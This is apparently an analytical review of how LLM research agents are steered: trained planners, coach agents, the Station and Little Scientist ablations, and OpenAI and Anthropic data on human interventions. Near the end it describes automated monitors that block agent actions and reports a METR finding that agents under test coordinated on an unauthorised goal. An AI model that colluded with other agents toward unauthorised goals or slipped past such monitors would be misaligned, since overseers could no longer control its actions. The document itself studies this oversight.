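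A more informative test is to attach a trained planner to a model that wasn't trained with it. A planner with 3 billion parameters raised Llama 3.3 70B from 77.0 to 86.3% on MATH. With a planner of the same size that was only prompted for the job, Llama reached 79.1%, and with a prompted 70B planner it reached 84.0%. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can make a model better at steering than a prompt alone can. Adding a planner uses more tokens, however. In the 2026 version of the paper, Chen, Li and Niu report an average of 780 tokens per MATH question for a small reasoner with a planner, compared with 222 for the same reasoner alone. The extra tokens would be enough for two more unguided attempts and a vote, which they didn't test.

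Constant direction may also be unnecessary. In *Player-Coach Teamwork*, a "player" agent carries out tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and a "coach" steps in only when the player is uncertain. The coach might clarify the goal or point out something the player overlooked. It has no special training, so its contribution is the rule for when it steps in. The companion paper, *Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent*, says the rule combines the normalised entropy of the probabilities of the player's options, which is near 1 when they are spread evenly, with the margin between the two most likely options. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give an entropy of 0.98 and a margin of 0.05, so the coach would probably step in. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.36 and a margin of 0.85, so it would probably not. Both papers report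 higher success rates and shorter runs than for single agents.

The rule's obvious weakness is that the coach does not intervene when the player is confident but wrong. The rule is also poorly suited to finding unexpected ideas, because a model is likely to be most confident, and so receive no coaching, when it follows a standard approach.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a steering agent that makes this judgement itself. After each update from the agents it supervises, it quickly checks whether they have drifted from their goal. It reasons at length about what to tell them only if it finds a problem. Unlike the controller in ACTS, it sees only part of what has happened, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process.

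*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used one copy of Llama 3.1 405B to direct another, without any training. The directing agent could choose to split a problem into parts, solve or refine a part, discard weak attempts or merge the results. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this scored 89.0%, compared with 77.4% for a single direct answer and 60.1 to 67.5% for fixed schedules of the same actions. The paper's headline gain of 29 points is over the worst fixed schedule. The gain over a single direct answer is 11.6 points, with about five times as many calls.

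However, the directing agent often chose different actions when given the same situation several times, and some of its choices showed that it had misunderstood the problem's constraints. Gimenes and colleagues therefore ran several copies at each step and took the most common choice. They name model size and the depth of decomposition as the main limits on this approach. Voting makes the decisions more consistent, but it would also discard an unusual choice that was better.

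### Better timing of familiar moves

The controllers in ACTS and rSIM choose strategies from a fixed list, so they can't invent new ones. They learn when to use moves that people already know, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking and stopping. Chen, Li and Niu acknowledge that their planner may do much worse when the list lacks a strategy the problem needs.

A choice among nine options carries at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of information, less than half the 7.6 bits in the earlier example, where a hint made a rare approach 200 times as likely. Several choices together carry more, but none names a method. When the controller in ACTS writes "Alternatively, suppose", the reasoner still has to generate the supposition. Such a prompt resembles the vague encouragement that did little to widen the range of metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

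More exploration can lower accuracy. When Xia and colleagues tripled the budget for the smallest reasoner on GPQA, the share of "explore" actions rose from 25% to 42% and accuracy eventually fell. They attribute the drop to the reasoner being too weak to develop the alternatives coherently.

ReMA's high-level agent writes its plans freely, so it could in principle propose a new approach. But its reward depends on how often a plan works. On a problem where a standard plan works 60% of the time and an unusual one 50%, training favours the standard plan. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding plans that lead to consistent answers, right or wrong, which encourages unusual plans even less. rSIM reduces the planner's reward in proportion to how often it uses its most frequent strategy. This is the only one of these rewards that directly favours variety, but the planner still relied heavily on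 self-reflection.

A controller may learn more than timing when the task has hidden rules. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a coach reads a record of an actor's attempt and writes a short piece of advice for another attempt. Both start as the same Qwen3 model, and only the coach is trained. The trained coach outperformed an untrained one in mathematics, but the gains were largest in text games whose rules the player has to discover. In those games, the coach learned to work out the rules from the actor's attempt and pass them on. Its advice supplies information about the task, as a good hint does, although that information was already in the actor's own experience.

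ReMA, ACTS, rSIM, Player-Coach and ARIES mainly report counts of correct answers, completed tasks, tokens or steps, none of which measure novelty. Chen, Li and Niu count the strategies in each solution, but they do so by searching for words such as "check" and "analyze", which also appear in routine work. Comparing guided attempts with unguided ones, as suggested earlier for Gemini's olympiad proofs, would take fairly little compute when the reasoner is frozen.

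### Transfer to new models and subjects

Both ACTS and rSIM controllers work to some extent with models and subjects that they did not train with.

| Controller | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTS | Qwen3 8B, five benchmarks | 0.2 to 2.7 points lower, 20 to 37% fewer tokens |
| ACTS | a Llama-based 8B reasoner, three mathematics benchmarks | within 2.5 points, 18 to 20% fewer tokens |
| ACTS | science questions with DeepSeek 7B | 38.9 → 46.8%, 48% fewer tokens |
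| rSIM, 1.5B planner based on Qwen | Llama 3.3 70B on MATH | 77.0 → 83.7% |
| rSIM, 3B planner based on Llama | Llama 3.3 70B on financial questions | 48.0 → 50.7% |

Xia and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the controller's success on science questions. The unguided reasoners' wrong attempts ran much longer than their right ones, regardless of subject, so a controller that had learned to cut short confused reasoning in mathematics could do the same in chemistry. Its timing seems to transfer because different models waste effort in similar ways.

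Subject knowledge transfers less well. The gain on financial questions was four more right answers out of 150, and Chen, Li and Niu note that such questions need specialised knowledge. When they trained their mathematics planners further on programming, HumanEval scores rose by 17 to 24 points, so the original planners had left much room for improvement in programming. Wan and colleagues tested their trained pairs on new problem sets but don't report attaching a trained high-level agent to a different solver.

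It is less clear whether a trained controller would help today's strongest models. The largest reasoner in the ACTS experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the strongest reasoner gained no accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B gained from rSIM, but it was not trained to reason at length, so it had more to learn about when to check its work. A controller has less to correct in a model that already checks its work and stops at sensible moments.

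Training a controller for open-ended research would also be expensive. During reinforcement learning, ACTS made eight attempts at each of its 7,500 training questions, or 60,000 attempts in a single pass. A 48-hour research run in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner cost $192 in model calls. At that price, 60,000 runs would cost about $11.5 million, and each would still need a reliable score.

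## Removing the supervising agent from a research system

A team that lacks the resources to train a controller can still find out what a prompted one contributes by removing it from a working system and rerunning the system. Two projects from 2026 did this and got nearly opposite results. Station recovered fewer findings without its Supervisor and its periodic self-assessments. In a system for designing algorithms, most of the guidance did no better than repeated sampling, and the most elaborate version did worst.

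### The Supervisor and the self-assessments

Station measures time in ticks. One tick passes when every active agent has received one message from the environment and sent one reply. A run lasts 300 ticks and starts with six agents, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents have no web access, and no human intervenes. They publish papers in an internal archive, where other agents can read and build on them.

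Du and Chung wanted to counter two problems that arise when research has no score. The streetlight effect is the tendency to study what is easy to study, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Judgment misalignment means that agents and human researchers disagree about which results are valuable. An agent can have either problem without the other. For example, it might work on a difficult question that no researcher cares about.

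The Supervisor addresses the streetlight effect by holding each agent to its own proposal. The commitment lasts at least 60 ticks, a fifth of the run, and the Supervisor checks on progress every 10 or 20 ticks. Its instructions forbid it to suggest research questions, methods or changes to code, so it shouldn't be a source of new ideas. The GPT-5.5 agent gives up its own research when it becomes the Supervisor, so a supervised run appears to have one fewer researcher.

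The self-assessments, called Meta Reflection, address judgment misalignment. Every 50 ticks, each agent pauses and GPT-5.5 writes the agent's next three replies, whatever model the agent normally runs on. GPT-5.5 plays an outside expert reviewing the agent's work. Station picks the questions at random from 11 sets. Some questions are about whether the agent has overstated its results or changes direction too quickly. Others prompt for novel ideas, methods from other fields, or assumptions that everyone in Station shares. Meta Reflection can therefore introduce new ideas, and for five of the six original agents those ideas come from a different model.

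### How many findings Station recovered

Du and Chung tested whether Station could rediscover the withheld findings of three recent conference papers. Before any run, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. A grading agent counted an item as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it. An author of one of the papers judged a sample of six reports without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the grading agent on 64 of 66 judgements.

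| Findings recovered (%) | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing network plans | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Hidden structure in language-model outputs | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| How recurrent networks represent time | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0–11.1 |
| Mean | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4–20.6 |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which a root agent delegates work to other agents. Du and Chung gave it an adapted version of the prompt OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture. AI Scientist-v2 explores experiments as a tree. The ranges in the table cover three models.

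Every other system had at least as much time for experiments as Station. Station wrote about twice as much text as Codex, but that doesn't explain its lead. After 100 ticks, when Station had written roughly as much as Codex did in total, it had already recovered 61.2% of the findings.

The ablation used only the first task, which concerns a network that plays a puzzle by pushing boxes onto targets. Four of the 11 findings concern reading the network's plans from its internal state, four concern how the plans form, and three concern changing a plan by altering the internal state. In three runs without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about 8.3 findings to 6.4. The drop was especially large for the findings about changing a plan, which require an agent to build on its earlier results. The average research project also shortened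 from 67.0 ticks to 55.5.

Even without either mechanism, Station did far better than Codex's 6.1% on this task. The two mechanisms account for about 18 points of a 70-point lead. The rest must come from other differences, such as the mix of models and the shared archive, which Du and Chung didn't test separately.

With three runs on each side, chance is hard to exclude. Even if every supervised run had beaten every unsupervised one, luck alone would produce that ordering one time in 20. It is also a little puzzling that supervised runs had already recovered 72.4% by tick 100, when an agent could have completed at most one 60-tick commitment. If the mechanisms caused the difference, much of their effect must have come early. Results for the unsupervised runs at tick 100 would help settle this, but Du and Chung don't report them.

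### Which mechanism helped

One example suggests how Meta Reflection could have contributed. An agent had developed a method for studying how the network keeps track of walls and corridors. Walls don't move, so the results had little to do with planning. GPT-5.5 recognised this limitation during a self-assessment, and the agent then applied the same method to the movable boxes to see how changes in their positions affected the plan. This was a modest reframing, because only the object of study changed. It is also only one selected case, and the agent might have thought of the boxes later without help.

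Du and Chung also report that agents deepened or validated their existing line of research after 71.7% of 92 self-assessments. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents do so at other times. The Supervisor also forbade most changes of direction, so agents had little choice but to continue.

Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so we don't know what either does alone. The Supervisor might provide the whole benefit by making agents persist, Meta Reflection might provide it by bringing GPT-5.5's judgement to agents that run on other models, or each might need the other. Testing all four combinations of the two mechanisms would be feasible. The three supervised runs ranged from 71.7 to 80.8%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting an effect of 9 points, half of the total, would take 16 × (5/9)² ≈ 5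 runs per combination, or 20 in all.

The benefit could also come from recall of training data. The paper behind the ablated task appeared in April 2025, and the models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026, so some models may have been trained on it. One set of self-assessment questions asks GPT-5.5 to recall how a human researcher solved a similar problem. If the paper was in its training data, these questions could have led it to recall part of the answer. Du and Chung note that direct prompting failed to recover most findings, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from recall.

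### Station's own ideas

Recovering known findings gives little information about unexpected ideas, so Du and Chung asked an author of the game-playing paper to rate 24 agent proposals that went beyond it. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, and said they focused on minor details that would reveal little about planning. This is one person's opinion and may not be independent, because the rater isn't named and Chung co-wrote the game-playing paper. But a rater with a stake in Station would have had a reason to give higher scores.

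The low ratings suggest that judgment misalignment persists despite both mechanisms. The streetlight effect also persists. On the task about recurrent networks, agents often worked on improving memory performance, which they could measure, and neglected the explanation of how the networks forget. The Supervisor can't correct this choice because its job is to keep agents on whatever direction they have picked.

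Station produced at least one result that seems both unexpected and effective. It concerned subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a "teacher" model's preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on number sequences the teacher wrote. This transfer had failed with a large set of trainable parameters, but the agents discovered that it worked if they trained only the early layers. The student's preference for cats then rose to about 30%, compared with 4% when they trained all layers. Du and Chung repeated the test with four other animals and saw the same pattern. Because there was only one run and no unsupervised version, this is a case report about the whole system and doesn't show what the guidance added.

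### A restart without the history

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested guidance on a problem that does have a score. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs, and the task was to write a program that finds these motifs. A "Scientist" agent states a hypothesis, predicts the score, changes the program and tests it. It must then reconcile its prediction with the result before its next attempt.

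A second agent steps in when several attempts in a row bring no improvement. Smith named it after Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished normal science from revolutions in which scientists reframe a whole field. The Kuhn agent runs on the same model as the Scientist and has the same instructions, but doesn't receive the record of past experiments. Smith reasons that a model that keeps reading about one approach will tend to continue with it.

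Instead of the history, the Kuhn agent receives a conjecture about the problem and an inspiration from another field, which the system generated at random beforehand. In Smith's example, the conjecture is that predictions for single mutations also hold for combinations of mutations, and the inspiration is load-bearing, redundancy and graceful failure in architecture. The agent then writes its own program, which the Scientist can refine if it scores well. A random pairing contains no evidence about which approach will work, so any benefit must come from making the model sample different ideas.

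The full system produced a program called DALE, which outperformed STREME, a widely used motif finder. On 132 datasets, DALE ranked a real binding sequence above a shuffled one 84.2% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for STREME, and it ran 11 times faster. But Smith had introduced the Kuhn agent along with better test data, more detailed feedback and other changes, so he couldn't tell what had helped. To find out, he removed parts of the system.

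### Ten versions and a one-shot baseline

Smith preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons and the main score before the first run. He tested ten versions of the system, called arms. Two kept the full scaffold, the set of prompts and files that makes the agent follow the scientific method. Four each removed or simplified one part of the scaffold, and the other four had no scaffold. Every arm ran ten times on GLM-4.7, a model from Z.ai, with 15 evaluated programs per run. Smith added some arms later and recorded these additions in 12 dated amendments.

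The baseline was a form of best-of-n in which independent agents each wrote one program without feedback. Smith collected 114 programs written with the full scaffold's prompt and 88 with a prompt that had no scaffold. He drew 15 scores at random, kept the highest, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single program scored 0.76 to 0.78 on average, but the best of 15 averaged 0.846 with either prompt.

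| Arm | Mean score after 15 programs | Compared with the no-scaffold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 | better |
| No reconciliation of predictions and results | 0.854 | better |
| No scaffold, but with files that record past work | 0.850 | better |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 | no clear difference |
| No scaffold | 0.846 | no clear difference |
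| No predictions | 0.843 | no clear difference |
| Full scaffold, but only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 | worse |
| No scaffold, and only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 | worse |
| Full scaffold with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | worse |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | worse |

Seven of the ten arms failed to beat this baseline, and only the minimal prompt clearly beat the other one. Some runs continued past 15 programs. With those later attempts included, the full scaffold reached 0.803 and the minimal prompt 0.891. The full scaffold used about 111 million tokens per run, 7 to 8 times as many as 15 independent attempts, mostly because the agent kept rereading its own files.

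The extra reasoning may have been of little use because the agent predicted its scores poorly. Depending on the arm, only 32 to 61% of the scores fell within the range the agent had predicted. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. Comparing results with such predictions gives an agent a poor basis for deciding what to change.

The study can't rank the individual parts of the scaffold. With ten runs per arm, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063 between two arms, and removing a single part usually changed the score by less. Smith had also registered a prediction that removing parts wouldn't improve the score, so he reports the opposite result as exploratory. But the gap of almost 0.1 between the minimal prompt and the full scaffold is large enough to take seriously.

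It would be wrong to conclude that agents gain nothing from working in a loop. The minimal-prompt agents saw their last attempt, and their scores rose by 0.116 during a run. They must have started at about 0.77, no better than a typical one-shot program, so their advantage came from repeated improvement. (Smith collected no one-shot programs with the minimal prompt, which would have been the proper comparison.)

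### Over-optimising a proxy score

The 15 datasets used in the ablation were a quick proxy for the result Smith cared about. He also tested the programs on 53 held-out sets of real binding sequences, which they had to tell apart from random stretches of the human genome. The large differences between arms almost disappeared. The best program from the full scaffold scored 0.8774, the best from the minimal prompt 0.8740, and the best of 197 one-shot programs 0.8757. These scores come from the best of many programs, so they don't show how well a typical run would do, but they give no reason to prefer any of the three methods.

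Optimising the proxy for too long made the programs worse. In one run without the scaffold, the proxy score climbed to 1.019 (it can exceed 1, apparently because it includes a speed bonus), while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The last programs from several other runs scored about 0.6 on the real data or returned no motifs.

Selection can cause the same problem without any iteration. Among the 114 one-shot programs written with the full prompt, the one with the highest proxy score did badly on the held-out test. A random sample of 15 programs includes it 13% of the time, and a sample of 60 does so 53% of the time. Always keeping the top scorer is therefore more likely to select the bad program as the number of attempts grows. The one-shot program that did best on the real data had a proxy score of only 0.802, so a supervisor that followed the proxy would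 probably have discarded it.

This risk applies to best-of-n baselines as well as to guidance. A supervisor could help by reading each program and asking whether it would work on other data, but Smith didn't test a supervisor that did this.

### What tests the Kuhn agent

Smith writes that the ablation showed the Kuhn agent was unnecessary, but none of the ten arms removes only that agent. The closest test is in a separate set of experiments, described in the supplementary material. These used CodeEvolve, an open-source system in which a model modifies a population of programs and the better ones survive. In one version, Smith added text that reframed the problem but did not give the system any notes from earlier work.

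One run of this version produced the study's best held-out score, 0.8819, but two repeats scored 0.8052 and 0.7022, so the three runs averaged 0.796. Smith's other CodeEvolve versions, including one with no added text, scored between 0.830 and 0.865. The reframing may have made results more variable without improving them on average. Variable results can be useful to someone who can pick out the best, but selecting by proxy score would have missed it here, because the run with the best held-out score had the lowest proxy score of the three.

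The record could easily be luck. Smith scored 36 programs from CodeEvolve and similar systems, and if these and the 197 one-shot programs all came from one distribution, the best of the 233 would be among the 36 with probability 36/233, or about 15%. Smith instead calculates a probability of 1/198, or about 0.5%, which is right only for a single program, chosen in advance, beating all 197 one-shot programs.

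The test also differs from the Kuhn agent's job because the text was part of the set-up, not a response to a stall. A proper test would take stalled runs and continue each in three ways: unchanged, restarted without the history, and restarted without the history but with a random reframing. The second condition is important because any improvement might come from discarding the history, and the arm that did best in the ablation was given only its last attempt.

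Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, tested random analogies. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned source, such as a mattress with the fine bristles of a toothbrush. The other half started from an unmet user need. About 900 people rated the ideas.

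The analogies made people's ideas more original but did not help the models overall. The models' ideas were already more original than people's on average, and only the highest-rated models gained, when the source was especially remote from the product. This fits Smith's results fairly well. A random analogy may give people an association they would have missed, while a model can often reach it without help. The models were from 2024 and 2025, though, and nobody built the products.

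### Reframings that use what went wrong

Other systems also intervene when a search stalls, but they give the guide more information. *AdaEvolve* (2026) gives a separate model the problem, the scoring program and recent failed attempts. The model identifies why the current approach falls short and suggests another, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) also includes the full history of earlier guidance and its results, so that the guide can avoid repeating advice that failed. In its example 50-iteration run, two stalls led to nine suggested directions. The first direction failed once, then produced a new best result on the second attempt.

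Such a guide has evidence about what doesn't work, which the Kuhn agent lacks. But it may also absorb the assumptions behind the failed attempts, which is the risk that Smith wanted to avoid. One example run can't show which effect is stronger, but comparing guides with and without the history on the same stalled searches could.

The most impressive reframing in this group of studies came from people. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, examined a mathematical problem on which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They rewrote the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions more easily. Every method they tried on the new formulation, including plain random sampling, reached 0.3482 for $20 or less. Changing the formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as search had under the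 old one.

Expert advice also helped ShinkaEvolve, another system that evolves programs. It matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs when the prompt included the advice, but in only one of three when the prompt just described the problem. These samples are tiny, but they are consistent with the reformulation result. A reframing seems to help much more when it comes from a guide who knows something about the problem than when it is random.

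### Do agents only recombine their training?

Smith draws a much broader conclusion from his results, arguing that agents don't reason their way to new knowledge and only sample and recombine what they learned in training. He says no method in his study reliably exceeded what the model could already produce in one attempt.

Results from Gideoni and colleagues support part of this. With Gemini 2.5 models, they found that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems at the same cost, and that a simple method that shows the model some of its earlier programs did so on six. The strength of simple baselines is therefore not limited to GLM-4.7.

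In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and never updated a belief in 71%. The model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation that the analysis could account for, while the scaffold explained 1.5%. But the two scaffolds tested were simple tool-calling loops without a supervisor, so this result doesn't show that supervision is useless.

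In the most relevant experiment, agents were given the first part of a successful earlier run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine tasks, but on harder ones, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will make use of a good first step.

Still, Smith's data don't establish his general claim. He treats the best of 197 one-shot programs as the best the model can already produce, but by the 3/n rule, 197 attempts could miss any program that appears less than about 1.5% of the time. Each one-shot attempt also used about a million tokens, so these attempts involved reasoning too. Finally, all the methods may have converged because no program can score much higher on the real data, in which case a method that reasons well would score about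 the same as one that only samples.

The agents also never received feedback from the held-out test. On the score they could see, the loops far exceeded the one-shot programs, reaching 0.999 with the minimal prompt compared with a one-shot maximum of 0.869, but much of that gain was overfitting. A loop can therefore optimize the wrong target very well, but we can't tell from this what it would do with a better one.

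Recombination isn't necessarily a limitation. DALE combines standard techniques with a new way of choosing starting patterns and ranking candidates, and it beat an established tool. Many good human ideas are new combinations of old parts too. If "recombining" includes anything a model builds from known techniques, the claim that models only recombine is hard to refute, but it doesn't rule out unexpected and effective ideas.

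Finally, the study has one author and tests one model on one task. According to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), some models are much better than others at improving programs step by step, and a stronger general model isn't always better at this. GLM-4.7 may benefit unusually little from a scaffold. Smith says loops might be more valuable on other problems.

### Why the two studies can both be right

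Smith's agents received a score for every program, and the system kept the best one, which settled much of what a controller would otherwise decide. Further instructions mainly gave the agents more text to read. Du and Chung's agents had no score, so they needed another source of guidance on whether to continue and whether their work was worth doing.

The studies also measured success differently. For Smith, one excellent program was enough, and a lucky attempt could produce it. Station's score counted many findings, some of which depended on earlier ones. Persistence matters much more when a result takes several steps than when a single step is enough. If a finding takes three follow-up steps and an agent continues to each with probability 0.6, it completes all three only 22% of the time. If a supervisor raises that probability to 0.9, the completion rate rises to 73%.

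The form of guidance also differed. In Station, GPT-5.5 read an agent's work and commented on it, usually for an agent running on another model. The Kuhn agent used the same model as the Scientist and received a random prompt without the history. A guide that reads the work can notice that walls don't move, while the Kuhn agent's analogy can suit the problem only by chance.

Station's advantage might still shrink against the kind of baseline that Smith used. Several unsupervised runs may recover different findings, so a report combining them could include more than the 57.9% that a single run recovers. Those runs would have to be shorter to match a supervised run's total ticks, but Station recovers most of its findings in the first 100 ticks. Three unsupervised runs of 100 ticks each, combined into one report, would therefore be a strong baseline for one supervised run of 300 ticks.

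## Human intervention in the daily use of agents

No human guided the agents in Station, but most people who use agents for research do intervene. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work with agents all day, and in September 2026 both companies published figures on how researchers and agents divide the work. These figures cover far more work than any experiment described so far, but they come from everyday use rather than tests of guidance.

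### Interventions in OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

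OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include many open-ended ones.

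If s is the share of tasks that succeed and v is the share of those successes that involved an intervention, the share that succeed without one is

s × (1 − v).

With s = 0.8 and v = 0.55, the result is 0.36. Because v is above one half, the result would be below 0.5 even if every task succeeded, so agents completed fewer than half of these tasks without help. They might have completed more if left alone, since someone who steps in after ten minutes never finds out whether the agent would have recovered.

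Most of this guidance must be brief. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. Even if people did nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time.

### The 80% time horizon

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated from OpenAI's results that an agent working without human help had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. This means that it completes four out of five tasks that would take a skilled person about that long.

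The evaluation organisation METR made this measure popular. It fits a curve of success probability against task length and reads off the length at 50% or 80%. The two lengths can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that older model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. For a logistic curve, the relation is

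ln(p/(1 − p)) = k × log₂(h/t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Putting in p = 0.8, t = 27 and h = 289 minutes gives k ≈ 0.41. The model would then complete about 71% of one-hour tasks.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. But METR's agents work alone, mainly on software tasks with clear success criteria. Naam's figure is for real research tasks in which people could step in at any time, so the two aren't directly comparable.

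As a rough check, applying the slope of the Opus 4.5 curve to Naam's 15 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Agents would then complete about 39% of five- to six-hour tasks without help, which is consistent with the limit of one half that follows from OpenAI's figures.

### Unblocking a task and changing its direction

An intervention can be as small as approving a download or restarting a crashed program, or as large as replacing the agent's whole approach. Stappers restarted Claude after random errors, while Lackenby changed the outcome by supplying a missing step. OpenAI counts tasks with at least one intervention but doesn't separate the kinds. If 55 out of 100 successful tasks involved an intervention, people may have redirected the agent in 50 of them or in only five.

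A person who only unblocks a task adds no idea. A correction falls somewhere between unblocking a task and adding an idea. For example, telling an agent "You used the wrong dataset" keeps the plan but may reverse the result.

The count can also miss changes of direction. A researcher who dislikes an agent's approach may close the session and start another with better instructions. If the second session succeeds without interruption, it looks unaided, although the researcher supplied the new direction in the opening message.

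OpenAI could probably sort the interventions with the same kind of classifier it used to judge success. The classifier could compare the agent's plan before and after each intervention, and check whether the message contained information the agent lacked. Sorting by the user's experience would also be useful. OpenAI breaks down the intervention rate by task length, but "researcher" in its figures means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures can't show whether experienced users intervene less often or at better moments.

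A fall in interventions would be hard to interpret. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that Claude chained more than 21 actions without human input, up from 10 six months earlier. People may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, because they had learned to write better instructions, or because they had stopped checking. A person could also have written the plan that all 21 actions followed.

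### Anthropic's automation levels

In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out at each level of a six-level scale. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research institute Epoch AI also listed more than 60 tasks in AI research. O\*NET is a database that divides American jobs into tasks.

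| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | nothing | everything |
| 1, marginal | occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | works as before |
| 2, assists | speeds up or improves parts of the task | drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | does large parts | directs closely, makes decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | does most of the task from a high-level request | supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
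| 5, autonomous | does the whole task | little or nothing |

"Leads" is a slightly misleading name for level 4, because a person still makes the request and can change the agent's course. In this report's terms, the agent does most of the object-level work, and a person does at least some of the meta-reasoning.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people direct the agent closely. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

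The rise from under 1% to 26% looks dramatic partly because the index counts work that crosses a threshold. Suppose autonomy were scored continuously, with everything above 3.5 counting as "leads", and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average rose from 2.8 to 3.3, the share above 3.5 would go from 1% to 25%. A half-level rise in the average could produce almost the whole reported increase.

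Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. These records probably contain much more about what agents did than about decisions people made in person, so they may understate human guidance. A model may also rate a similar model's work too generously or too strictly. To test this, people could rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. The two sets of ratings would probably still differ somewhat, since Epoch AI calls its own ratings with this scale "quite subjective".

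METR later examined Anthropic's research from outside, with access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises one conclusion, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

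This supports reading "leads" as supervised work. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### Interventions by automated monitors

People can't read everything agents do at this scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In a month with over a billion decisions, it blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

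A monitor of this kind limits what an agent may do but doesn't choose a research direction. It is necessary because an agent can have an unexpected and effective idea that nobody wanted. For example, METR found in an August 2026 investigation, listed in its *Featured Research*, that agents under test had coordinated on an unauthorised goal.

### Who chooses the ideas

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some evidence on whether people also let agents choose ideas. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents wrote by Epoch AI's six phases of research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. That small share doesn't prove that agents had little influence on plans, since deciding to abandon an approach takes one sentence, while the code for the next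 approach may take thousands of lines.

Anthropic's logs of scientists outside the company support the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes a study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The study compares the share of sessions devoted to each activity with the share of working time researchers normally spend on it.

| Activity | Working time (%) | Claude sessions (%) | Claude Code sessions (%) |
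|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Data collection | 28.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

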